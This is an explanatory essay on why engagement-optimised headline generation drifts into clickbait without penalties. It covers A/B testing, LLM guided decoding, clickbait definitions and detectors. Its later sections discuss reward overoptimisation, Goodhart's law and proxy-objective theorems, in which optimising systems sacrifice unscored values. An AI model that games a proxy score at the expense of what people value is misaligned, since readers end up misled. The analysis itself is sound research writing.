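# Why optimising headlines for engagement produces clickbait when nothing penalises it

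## How headlines are tested for clicks, and the claim about clickbait

Online publishers compete for readers largely through headlines, because the headline is often all a reader sees before deciding whether to open an article. A clickbait headline attracts clicks by withholding, inflating or distorting what the article supports. Publishers have counted clicks on alternative headlines for more than a decade, and some now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write them. Chartbeat, which sells audience measurement to newsrooms, described a rise in AI-assisted headlines in *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, its analysis of tests from the first half of 2025.

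Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* that a system aiming only at attention produces clickbait when nothing in the system penalises it, and that this is avoidable. To judge their argument, readers need to know something about how publishers measure clicks and how a language model produces a headline.

### Click-through rate and the A/B test

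The usual measure of a headline's success is its click-through rate, which is clicks divided by views, where a view (or "impression") is one showing of the headline to a visitor. The rate alone is a poor measure of how well a headline is written, because it also depends on the topic and the audience. Even a badly written headline about a famous singer will probably get a higher rate than one about municipal bonds, and the mix of visitors to a site changes from day to day.

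Publishers run A/B tests to isolate the effect of wording. They show different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen groups of visitors over the same period, then compare how often each group clicks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the headline, so if the click rates differ by more than chance can explain, the headline caused the difference.

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, ran such a test on an article about the death penalty. One headline read "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". The other called the execution of innocent people reason enough to end the death penalty, then closed with the teaser "But This?" The first drew 19 clicks in 3,017 views (0.63%), and the second drew 26 clicks in 2,974 views (0.87%).

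Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, attributes the 38% gain in this pair to framing, not content. The arithmetic is right, but the gain is seven clicks. If the two headlines were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 27% of such tests. A publisher would need roughly 20,000 views of each headline to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance threshold.

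In a clearer test, reported by Jung and An (2026) in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Jung and An searched 4,305 Upworthy tests and found at least one pair of headlines with significantly different click rates in 67% of them. In the other third, no two headlines differed significantly, even though editors typically tried about four per article. A single test is therefore weak evidence about wording in general, and finding out whether questions, numbers or dark hints attract readers requires pooling thousands of tests.

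### The Upworthy archive

For that pooling, researchers have mostly relied on Upworthy's records. The site set out to win large audiences for socially worthwhile stories, and it became known for headlines that many people called clickbait. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) recounts how the founders changed the caption of one early success from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...", and the video attracted 17 million views. That story is an anecdote, since nobody can know how the old caption would have done over the same days. The company later made a habit of testing every article, which produced better evidence.

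*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of every test that Upworthy ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. Its 32,487 tests compared 150,817 versions, which received 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. Each version is a "package" of a headline, an image and sometimes a short text. Because some tests varied the image, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, kept only the 17,681 tests of headlines alone. They put the average click-through rate across the whole archive at 1.52%.

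Upworthy's writers and editors drafted several packages for each story. Each time a browser requested a page, the site's software picked one of them at random. Only one test ran on the site at a time. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then either published a package, usually the leading one, or wrote new ones and tested again.

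Technology companies run huge numbers of experiments but rarely release the data. Anyone can download the Upworthy data, however, which includes the exact text of each headline with its views and clicks. Matias (2024) thinks the archive may still be the largest open collection of randomised trials in the social sciences, and says dozens of researchers have used it. It remains a standard resource, and Jung and An used it in November 2026 to compare current language models.

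The archive also has a known fault. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, probably lacked proper randomisation. They believe that from June 2013 to January 2014 a cache (stored copies of pages that help a site handle heavy traffic) was serving one version to everybody for a while and then switching to the next. Visitors at different hours therefore saw different headlines, and the hour could affect the clicks. Matias and colleagues advise researchers to exclude these tests from causal studies, which leaves about 25,500. Seven research teams had already published causal findings from the archive. Matias reports that all seven repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and that no finding changed materially.

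Some limits of the data are harder to correct. Upworthy sometimes placed the test package at the bottom of a page, so a recorded view does not guarantee that anyone read the headline. Editors had no concept of a neutral control version and tested only the packages they thought most likely to succeed, so the data mostly compare headlines that were all meant to attract clicks. The archive holds only totals for each package and does not record whether readers finished the article, felt cheated or came back. It covers a single English-language publisher from more than ten years ago, whose readers came mostly from social media. It is good evidence of what made that audience click but much weaker evidence of what makes a headline good.

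### How a language model writes a headline

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special end token. The rule may take the most likely token each time, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives more varied wording. In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this conversion of probabilities into text "decoding".

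A developer who wants more engaging headlines can intervene at several points. The easiest is the prompt, the text that the model starts from, because changing it leaves the model itself unchanged. A prompt can contain an instruction, the original headline and a few examples, and a small change in the instruction can have large effects. Aperstein and colleagues used prompts to produce clickbait for training their classifiers. They gave a model the headline "The White House budget chief expects delay in hitting debt limit" and instructed it to hold back essential details and add no new facts. The model changed "expects" to "reveals" and added "shocking", producing "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit".

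Prompting relies only on what a model has already learned about engaging headlines, which may be a poor guide to what readers do. Jung and An prompted a fairly small model to predict which of two Upworthy headlines readers would click, and it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After further training on Upworthy's click records, the same model was right 86.5% of the time.

This further training is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model itself. A developer can take the winning and losing headlines from each past test and adjust the model's internal numbers to make wording like the winner's more probable. Sudhir describes fine-tuning on A/B results as the standard way to align a model with engagement. In the death-penalty test, it would nudge the model towards "But This?" based on seven clicks. Over thousands of tests, much of that noise should cancel out, and the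 model should become more likely to produce wording that wins consistently, whether or not it is fair to the article.

Guided decoding leaves the model alone and changes the odds of each token while the headline is taking shape. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, introduced the version that Aperstein and colleagues adapted. It needs a second, usually much smaller model: a classifier that reads an unfinished text and estimates whether the finished text will have some chosen property. The rule for combining the two models comes from Bayes' theorem:

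P(next token | text so far, property) ∝ P(property | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far)

The last factor is the language model's ordinary probability, and the factor before it comes from the classifier. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying the factors, the software rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In this invented example, the desired property is "free of clickbait" and the headline so far reads "Budget chief". The language model gives "expects" a probability of 60%, "reveals" 30% and "warns" 10%. The classifier estimates the chance that the finished headline will be free of clickbait at 0.9 after "expects", 0.3 after "reveals" and 0.6 after "warns". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.54, 0.09 and 0.06, which rescale to 78%, 13% and 9%. "Reveals" is now less than half as likely as before. Guided decoding therefore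 makes some words less likely without ruling them out, and Yang and Klein acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the desired property in every output.

The same method can push towards engagement if the classifier detects engaging features instead. Aperstein and colleagues combine a classifier that rewards chosen features of engaging headlines with a clickbait scorer that lowers the odds of tokens that make clickbait more likely. The scorer is a negative constraint, which is any part of a system that penalises or forbids unwanted wording, whatever its engagement score. Developers can also impose negative constraints by forbidding exaggeration in the prompt or removing misleading winners from the data before fine-tuning.

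### The claim and the evidence it needs

Aperstein and colleagues conclude in a March 2026 study that "clickbait is not an inevitable byproduct of engagement optimization" and that "it emerges when negative constraints are absent". Their evidence comes from rewriting headlines with the clickbait scorer switched off and then on. They report that rewriting with the scorer off frequently introduced exaggeration, implied secrecy (suggesting that somebody is hiding something when the article doesn't show this) or emotional distortion (more fear, outrage or excitement than the facts warrant).

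Either of the two statements could be true without the other. One good example of an alternative is enough to prove that clickbait is not inevitable, but the same headlines must pass two tests. Real readers must click on them more often than on plain versions, and a comparison with the articles must show that they do not mislead. A system that merely tones its headlines down passes only the second test. The rewriting study did not test its headlines on readers, and it leaves human judgments and real engagement data to future work.

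The statement that clickbait emerges without constraints is a general causal claim. Testing it requires at least a comparison in which the same system rewrites the same headlines with and without the penalty, and someone counts the clickbait in each batch. The instruction must ask for engaging headlines without asking for exaggeration, since otherwise a model that exaggerates is only following instructions. Even a clean result would show only what one penalty does in one system. Generalising further requires a reason to think that optimising for clicks leads to clickbait, and the obvious reason is that clickbait gets more clicks. The Upworthy tests bear directly on whether it does. If readers avoided manipulative headlines, a system optimising for clicks could end up writing honest ones even without a penalty.

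The condition that any penalty for clickbait be absent is also hard to meet. Developers train most commercial language models to be helpful and safe before any newsroom uses them, so removing one clickbait penalty may leave other restraints in place. Clickbait that appears despite that training would be some evidence for the claim, but a lack of clickbait would be hard to interpret.

All of these tests depend on recognising clickbait, and researchers do not agree on what it is. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2021), in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, call the Upworthy archive "by definition a clickbait dataset" because its editors wrote every headline to maximise clicks. By that standard, any headline optimised for clicks is clickbait, and Aperstein and colleagues would be wrong by definition. Their claim makes sense only if clickbait means something narrower.

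## What separates clickbait from an engaging headline

Headline writers were using questions, vivid words and a little mystery long before the web. Researchers have distinguished clickbait from other such headlines in two ways. Some treat it as ordinary headline craft taken too far, so it differs from good writing only in degree. Others say it deceives readers or breaks a promise to them, which makes it different in kind. The choice of definition affects what a negative constraint should do. A system can correct excess by toning its headlines down, but to prevent deception it has to compare each headline with the article.

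### The same devices, out of proportion

Aperstein and colleagues take the first view, treating curiosity, emphasis and emotion as legitimate tools that become clickbait when a writer amplifies them beyond what an editor could defend. To make this idea concrete enough to train models on, they list ten headline attributes and pair an honest use of each with a clickbait use.

| Attribute | Honest use | Clickbait use |
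|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Reveals part of the story and keeps the core fact | Withholds an essential fact to force a click |
| Emphasis | Matches the strength of the wording to the event | Overstates importance, impact or certainty |
| Emotional framing | Brings out emotion that the facts already carry | Stirs fear, outrage or excitement out of proportion to the facts |
| Salience | Leads with the most newsworthy point, in context | Leads with a dramatic or marginal point at the expense of balance |
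| Structure | Orders or compares the main information | Uses absolute rankings or inflated lists |
| Reference | Leaves a detail for the article to supply, without misleading | Uses vague nouns or pronouns to create a mystery |
| Addressing the reader | Signals why the story matters to the reader | Urges or pressures the reader to click |
| Narrative | Indicates that more follows but keeps the essentials | Stops before the outcome, as a cliffhanger |
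| Conceptual framing | Draws a new but factual connection | Forces a misleading link between unrelated things |
| Questions | Frames a real uncertainty | Builds in a false premise or exaggerated stakes |

The clickbait column repeats ten tactics that Nofar, Portal and colleagues catalogued the year before in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025). Aperstein belonged to both teams. The argument depends on the honest column, which is new and implies that every clickbait tactic has a respectable counterpart.

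Every headline leaves something out, so omission alone does not make one clickbait. The rubric's test is whether the missing fact is essential, which depends on when the headline appears as well as its wording. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, had to judge many such cases when they labelled 3,500 Spanish-language news tweets. In June 2020, one headline reported that a golfer had tested positive for coronavirus during a PGA Tour tournament. They did not count it as clickbait, even though it left out the golfer's name, because the tour's first case was news in itself. In November 2020, a headline with almost the same form reported that a Real Madrid player had tested positive before a match against Inter. They counted that one as clickbait because matches were going ahead anyway by then, and readers needed to know which player would be missing.

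Emphasis best fits the idea that clickbait and engaging headlines differ in degree. A strong word is fair when the event is equally strong. Mordecki and colleagues accept "bloody" for a fight over control of the Sinaloa drug cartel. But a model added "shocking" to the White House budget story, where the event didn't justify it. A writer can also exaggerate subtly by overstating certainty, for example by changing "may raise the risk" to "raises the risk".

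An emotional headline is clickbait when the feeling does not come from the facts. A report of a fatal fire will distress readers however soberly a journalist writes it, and its headline may reflect that. A clickbait publisher starts with the reaction it wants and writes the headline to provoke it, although the facts alone would not.

All three comparisons require reading the article. Aperstein and colleagues define clickbait uses as going "beyond what is supported by the article" or as "disproportionate to the facts", and nobody can measure either from the headline alone. Some of the ten attributes also aren't matters of degree. For example, the premise of a question is either true or false, and gentler phrasing doesn't make a false premise true.

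### Deception and broken promises

The second view starts from the reader, who has to click before seeing the content. *YTClickbait21K* (2026), a dataset of YouTube clickbait, describes clickbait as a gap between what a headline promises and what the content delivers. An interviewee quoted by Poynter, an American journalism institute, blames most disappointment on "a promise of value that isn't met". On this view, a publisher may tease as much as it likes, provided the article delivers what the headline promised.

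Mordecki and colleagues think a headline can be clickbait even if the article keeps its promise. They cite a headline inviting readers to find out the day's unofficial dollar rate in Argentina. The article gave the rate, 145 pesos, but the number would have fitted in the headline. They define clickbait as deliberately omitting information to arouse curiosity and win the click. They had to drop "deliberately" when labelling headlines, because an annotator cannot see a writer's intentions.

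The philosophy of manipulation offers a firmer basis for treating clickbait as different in kind from an engaging headline. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at a result by means chosen without concern for showing people reasons. Honest persuaders also want a result, but they try to get it by giving others a reason to act. Klenk borrows the example of a politician who uses sound arguments only because they work best on her voters. He considers her manipulative because she would switch to bad arguments if those worked better.

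On this account, toning down the language may not be enough, because a mild headline chosen with no regard for the reader's reasons is still manipulative. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden, so the account also covers tricks that everyone recognises, such as "You won't believe what happened next". Manipulation also requires no bad intent. Klenk applies the account to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, which serve to keep people watching and do not depend on whether a video gives anyone a good reason to watch it.

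Klenk's test depends on how someone chose the wording, not on the wording itself, so a system that maximises clicks would be manipulative even when its winning headline was plain and accurate. Testing the claim about missing constraints requires counting the clickbait in a batch of headlines, and nobody could do that with this definition. Klenk acknowledges that the account could class too much generative AI as manipulative, and suggests comparing the means chosen with those that someone trying to reveal reasons would have picked. A usable version of the deception view would define clickbait as a headline that attracts readers by leading them to expect something the article does not support.

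### Exaggeration, implied secrecy and emotional distortion

The three faults that Aperstein and colleagues report in their unpenalised headlines can all be described as mismatches between a headline and its article. A headline exaggerates when it makes an event seem larger, more important, more harmful or more certain than the article supports. Implying secrecy is a fault when the article shows no concealment, and emotional language is a fault when it conveys feeling that the facts don't warrant. Whether a phrase is clickbait therefore depends on the article. "Behind closed doors" is a good headline for an investigation into illegal private meetings, but not for an article that shows no concealment.

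Aperstein and colleagues illustrate implied secrecy in their sample headlines, although they do not define it and it is not among the ten attributes. They gave a model the headline "Switzerland urges voters to keep the fee for public broadcasters" and told it to provoke disproportionate alarm. It wrote "What remains hidden about Switzerland's public broadcaster fee debate". The model was told to provoke an emotion but also implied a secret that the original headline did not mention, so the tactics are hard to separate in practice.

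That headline presupposes that something is hidden, which is close to a false claim. Other headlines imply secrecy using only true statements. Suppose a mayor gives a speech about flood defences and a newspaper runs "Mayor silent on school closures in speech". The headline is true, because the mayor did not mention schools. But readers know that headlines are short, so they assume each detail is there for a reason, and the most likely reason to report a silence is that the mayor was avoiding the subject.

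Linguists have described the same mechanism in real headlines. *Pragmatic mechanisms of manipulation in Russian online media* (Apresjan and Orlov, 2022) analyses clickbait that has an obvious reading, which the article contradicts, and a much less obvious one, which it confirms. *Deceptive clickbaits in the relevance-theoretic lens* (Jodłowiec) examines headlines that exploit what their wording leaves open. Scott (2023) notes that such headlines can look like those of traditional newspapers, whereas older clickbait was recognisable by its hyperbole and stock phrases.

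Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, use a model to check for this kind of deception. The model writes down what a reader would understand from the headline and image alone, and then from the whole article. If the difference substantially changes the apparent nature or implications of the event, they label the preview misleading, even if every word in it is correct. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article stresses public worry about aggressive operations against ordinary immigrants. They also cite a finding that people share more than 75% of links on social media without opening them, so an article that corrects a false impression doesn't help those people.

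### Six headlines for one article

An invented example shows where the two views differ. The town of Aldmere will close its public swimming pool for six weeks from 5 January to replace an old boiler. The normal maintenance budget will cover the work, and swimming lessons will move to a nearby school. Councillors compared the bids in a private session, as they do for every contract, and published the minutes the next day, and nobody has complained.

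| Version | Headline | Degree view | Deception view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Aldmere pool to close for six weeks from 5 January for new boiler | Not clickbait | Not clickbait |
| Partly disclosed | Aldmere pool closes for six weeks in January: where will lessons go? | Not clickbait | Not clickbait |
| Key fact withheld | Find out which Aldmere leisure facility is closing for six weeks | Clickbait | Not clickbait |
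| Inflated | Aldmere families devastated as boiler disaster shuts pool | Clickbait | Clickbait |
| Literally true but misleading | Aldmere councillors met behind closed doors before pool closure | Unclear | Clickbait |
| Dull and false | Aldmere pool to close for two weeks in March for repainting | Not clickbait | Not clickbait, but inaccurate |

The views agree about the inflated headline, which contains both exaggeration and emotional distortion. Toning it down by replacing "disaster" with "replacement" and removing "devastated" leaves an honest headline.

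They disagree about the withheld fact. The headline is accurate and the article answers it at once, so no reader is deceived. But the writer has left out "pool", the one word that would let most people decide whether they care. This omission is unacceptable under the rubric, and Mordecki and colleagues condemn it too. It is acceptable under a strict deception view, which seems a weakness of that view, since the headline wastes the time of everyone who doesn't swim.

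The closed-doors headline causes the opposite problem. It has no strong adjective or cliffhanger to tone down, and a plainer version, "Councillors held private session before pool closure", would mislead just as much. It might count as a salience problem under the rubric because it puts a marginal fact first, but fixing it means adding context or choosing another fact. Degree describes how strongly a writer uses a device, while whether the headline misleads depends on the article. A definition that covers withholding, inflating and distorting has to draw on both views.

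The repainting headline is wrong about the length, the date and the reason, but it would attract nobody. It would count as clickbait if clickbait simply meant deception, so a definition based on deception must also require that the false expectation helps to win the click. Clickbait and inaccuracy are separate faults that need separate checks, because a penalty for clickbait would miss the repainting headline and a check of each stated fact would miss the one about closed doors.

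### Sensationalism, rage bait and misinformation

Sensationalism presents events in a shocking or lurid way, but it doesn't have to withhold information. Mordecki and colleagues give the example of a video headline about a crocodile eating two sharks on an Australian beach. They do not call it clickbait because readers can learn what happened without clicking. Aperstein and colleagues do list sensationalism as a clickbait tactic, but they mean selecting dramatic details at the expense of balance. The crocodile headline would not be clickbait by their definition either, because the dramatic event is what the story is about.

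Rage bait provokes anger to get a response. *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars now distinguish it from "information bait", which relies on curiosity. An accurate quotation can be rage bait if a publisher selects it to infuriate people. Rage bait may also succeed without a click, since angry readers can share or comment on the headline itself. It overlaps with emotional distortion only when the anger exceeds what the facts justify.

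Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever its purpose or style. Some clickbait is misinformation, such as a headline announcing a death that never happened. The Argentine dollar headline is not misinformation, and Michaluk and colleagues also observe that clickbait is not always factually false.

### What clickbait detectors detect

If people disagree about which headlines are clickbait, software trained on their labels will too. For the third study in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (2021), Molina, Sundar and colleagues ran four clickbait detectors on the same 371 headlines from reliable and unreliable websites. Each detector had a reported accuracy between 90% and 96%. All four agreed on only 175 headlines (47%), classifying 139 as clickbait and 36 as not clickbait.

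This level of agreement is low. Four detectors with those accuracies and a shared idea of clickbait would all agree at least 72% of the time, even if no two of them ever made a mistake on the same headline. Either their accuracy fell sharply on these headlines or they were not detecting the same thing. But they were not answering at random. Given how often each detector chose "clickbait", which can be calculated from the pairwise results, unrelated answers would have been unanimous about 20% of the time.

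Molina and colleagues suspect that the four detectors disagreed because of their training data. Two were trained on headlines that people had labelled one by one. The other two were trained on headlines labelled by the source's reputation, so anything from BuzzFeed counted as clickbait and anything from the *Wall Street Journal* did not. The two trained on human labels agreed most often, on 78% of headlines. The two trained on reputation agreed on only 64%, so a similar labelling method did not guarantee similar answers. Detectors could also agree and be wrong, as when all four classified "Greatest Military Coup Ever Could Now Be Underway on U.S. Soil" as not clickbait.

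Those detectors are old, and it is easier to see what newer ones respond to. Michaluk and colleagues combined a language model's representation of each headline with 15 readable features, including superlatives, numerals and words such as "you". Their detector reached an F1 of 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed clickbait and false alarms. Without the features it reached 0.86. Nofar and colleagues also trained a second classifier to name which of the ten tactics a headline uses. Their detector also reached 0.91, while general models working from prompts scored only 0.40 to 0.47. But GPT-4o wrote the clickbait in their dataset, following instructions to use one tactic or combination at a time, and such examples are probably tidier than what publishers write. Both teams tested their detectors on labels of the kind used in training, and the four detectors in Molina's study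 had also looked accurate on that sort of test.

Other researchers have tried to measure how strong clickbait is. For the Webis Clickbait Corpus, a standard collection of Twitter posts, five crowd workers rated each post at one of four levels from 0 to 1. Michaluk and colleagues split the median ratings at 0.5 into clickbait and not clickbait, which puts mild clickbait in the same class as none. *ClickGuard* (2026), a tool that displays an icon beside each headline, shows readers a probability instead. That doesn't measure strength either, because a detector can give a 95% probability that a headline is clickbait when the headline is only mildly manipulative.

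Human judges seem to agree more when the question is clearer. For *What Makes You CLIC* (2025), a study of Croatian headlines, five annotators judged each headline without seeing the article. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mordecki and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.825 with detailed criteria, although two of them had written those criteria. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), annotators looked for deceptive titles, bias, propaganda and misinformation. They agreed most about deceptive titles, which the study attributes to how simple it is to compare a title with its article.

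A negative constraint built on a detector uses that detector's definition of clickbait. Swapping one of Molina's four detectors for another would have changed the classification of 22% to 36% of the headlines. A detector whose only input is the headline, such as Aperstein and colleagues' scorer, cannot determine whether "disaster" is an exaggeration or whether anyone held a secret meeting. It can only learn which wording usually accompanies clickbait, so it may penalise a fair headline about a real disaster and pass the one about closed doors.

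Giving the detector the article helps with this, but the small model that Li and colleagues started with caught only 42% of misleading previews even with the full text. Training it to compare the two impressions raised that to 88%, but also raised false alarms on honest previews from 5% to 16%. The benchmark contains only cases on which two larger models agreed, so the detector would probably do worse on borderline headlines.

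## Why a score that counts only attention can favour manipulation

A penalty that sometimes hits honest headlines is worth having only if the system would otherwise drift into clickbait. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The score counts attention and nothing else.
2. Some manipulative headline for the article scores higher than any honest one.
3. The generator, meaning whatever proposes the headlines, can find it.
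4. Nothing else holds the generator back.

If all four are true, a system that picks the highest-scoring headline it can find will pick a manipulative one.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If the score also rewarded accuracy, an honest headline could score highest. If readers clicked most on the best honest headline, a system optimising for clicks would publish it even with no penalty for manipulation. A generator that could produce only sober drafts would never produce the manipulative headline that would otherwise win, and an editor with a veto could reject such a headline.

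The argument assumes that readers will click on a clickbait headline more often than on any honest headline the system might have found, including a lively one. Whether this is true depends on the article. When a famous singer dies, the bare fact may attract as many clicks as any embellishment, whereas embellishing a story about municipal bonds could attract many more. The argument therefore predicts clickbait for some articles, but it doesn't predict how many.

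The argument does not assume that anyone intends to deceive. Suppose a program makes small random changes to a headline, shows each version to readers and keeps whichever gets more clicks. The program has no information about the article, so it cannot intend to misrepresent it. It will still end up with manipulative wording if that is what readers click on, even if its designers only wanted a popular website.

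These conditions are sufficient for clickbait but not necessary. A model may also write clickbait because a prompt asks for it or a penalty is too weak to prevent it. Finding clickbait in a system that penalises it would therefore not refute the argument.

### An invented example

Suppose a writer can turn up the devices in a headline (questions, strong words, a little mystery) on a scale of strength, s, where 0 is a plain headline. All the numbers here are invented. The click rate, in per cent, is

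1 + 0.4s − 0.02s²

so stronger devices attract more readers, but each step adds less than the one before. Up to s = 4 the article supports the wording, and harm is zero. Beyond that point harm is 0.1(s − 4)², on a scale where one unit of harm cancels out one percentage point of clicks.

The slope of the click curve is 0.4 − 0.04s, which falls to zero at s = 10. Maximising clicks alone therefore leads to s = 10, where the click rate is 3.0% and the harm is 3.6. Subtracting the harm from the clicks gives −0.6, which is worse than the plain headline's 1.0.

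If the system subtracts harm from its score with a weight of 1, the slope beyond s = 4 becomes 0.4 − 0.04s − 0.2(s − 4), which reaches zero at s = 5. The click rate there is 2.5% and the harm is 0.1. The penalised system keeps three-quarters of the extra clicks and avoids 97% of the harm. With these numbers, Aperstein and colleagues are right that clickbait appears when nothing penalises it and that a system can gain readers while avoiding nearly all of it.

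The result depends on the click curve. If readers tire of the devices sooner, the rate might be 1 + 0.4s − 0.05s². That curve peaks at a click rate of 1.8% when s = 4, the point where harm would begin. The winning headline is then harmless, even though the score still counts only clicks, the generator can still reach any strength and nobody has imposed a penalty. We can't tell from algebra whether clicks stop rising before or after a headline starts to promise more than its article delivers, so the premise about readers needs evidence from real headlines.

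### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

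*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all four can affect headlines. In the regressional kind, picking the headline with the highest score also selects for luck. The death-penalty headline that won its test by seven clicks may be an example. Luck makes a winner look better than it is, but it does not favour manipulative wording over honest wording, so it cannot produce clickbait by itself.

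The invented example is closer to the extremal kind, in which the measure and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Up to s = 4, more clicks don't harm the reader, and a publisher who had seen only headlines in that range might reasonably conclude that clicks measure quality well. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, typical outputs avoid the problem, but optimising too hard leads away from them.

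Causal failures come from treating a sign of quality as its cause. Important events attract clicks and lead reporters to use dramatic words, so clicks and dramatic words go together in past data. Adding dramatic words to a report of a minor event may raise its clicks, but the event remains minor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

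The adversarial kind involves someone else with different aims, such as a freelance writer who is paid per click and learns what the publisher's software favours.

How bad the result is depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the effect is weak. When extreme errors are common enough, a higher score tends to mean a worse result among the highest-scoring options. Chance variation in a large A/B test resembles the first case, while a stock phrase that attracts huge numbers of clicks whatever the article contains would be closer to the second.

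### When the score leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more specific result about scores that omit things people care about. In their model people value several attributes of the world, and the system's score counts only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and the score rises with each attribute it counts.
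- The attributes compete for a limited resource, so cutting back on one always makes room for more of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level, or floor.
- The system keeps optimising until its score is as high as it can go.

If such a system settles, every attribute omitted from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource for something included in the score, and raise the score, which means the score was not yet at its maximum.

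An omitted attribute can reach its floor without disaster if that floor is high enough. The main theorem gives two conditions under which overall value falls below any chosen level. The first is compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total value of 20. If the score counts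 only revenue and engagement quality, maximising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so the total value falls to 14.1. If the score counts only revenue, the total value falls to 10.

Teasing and explaining also compete for a limited resource in headlines, which have room for perhaps a dozen words. But the theorem assumes that giving up an omitted attribute always makes room for more of a counted one. For headlines, this means a writer can always gain clicks by giving up some accuracy. That is close to the premise about readers that needs proving, so the theorem cannot establish it. The assumption is false in the second version of the invented example, where going beyond s = 4 reduces both accuracy and clicks.

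Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the outcome still depends on the floors. Suppose people value happiness and beauty equally, but the score counts only happiness. In Neth's example, the system ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty whether it starts with 2 of each or 3 of each, which is a slight improvement on a total of 4 but a loss from a total of 6. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a poor measure can do damage in those cases too.

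Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance holds if the best achievable state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the score then cannot lead to the best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the score then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

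Actual Balance is plausible for a news organisation whose headlines are mostly accurate, because no number of clicks would make up for headlines that had nothing to do with their articles. It fails for a site whose headlines are already that inaccurate, because they can't become any less accurate.

These results describe where optimisation ends, not how soon the damage starts. A little optimisation may even help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reports something similar for much more capable systems and much worse outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, competence causes the harm, and limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. In the invented example, a generator that could not go beyond s = 5 would do exactly as well as the penalised one. Improving the generator without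 changing the score could therefore make its headlines worse.

Neth also considers stopping when things start to get worse. That requires somebody to notice, and a dashboard of clicks would not help, because clicks in the invented example keep rising from s = 5 to s = 10.

### Kinds of negative constraint

Developers, publishers and readers can constrain a generator in several ways. The table applies each kind of constraint to the invented example, using the original click curve.

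| Constraint | How it works | Effect in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Subtracts a multiple of the estimated harm from the score | A weight of 1 gives s = 5; a weight of 0.1 gives s = 8 and harm of 1.6 |
| Hard limit | Rules out wording beyond a fixed level of harm, whatever its clicks | Allowing no harm gives s = 4 and a click rate of 2.28% |
| Instruction | Tells the generator what to avoid | Between s = 4 and s = 10, depending on how well the generator follows it |
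| Filter on finished text | Checks complete headlines and rejects some | If every draft is at s = 8 or above, a strict filter leaves nothing to publish |
| Limit on movement | Restricts how far training moves a model from its starting point | A limit of 3 steps gives s = 3 from a plain start, but s = 9 from a start at 6 |
| Readers' refusal | Readers who feel misled stop clicking or returning | If each unit of harm costs 0.1 points of later clicks, s = 8 |

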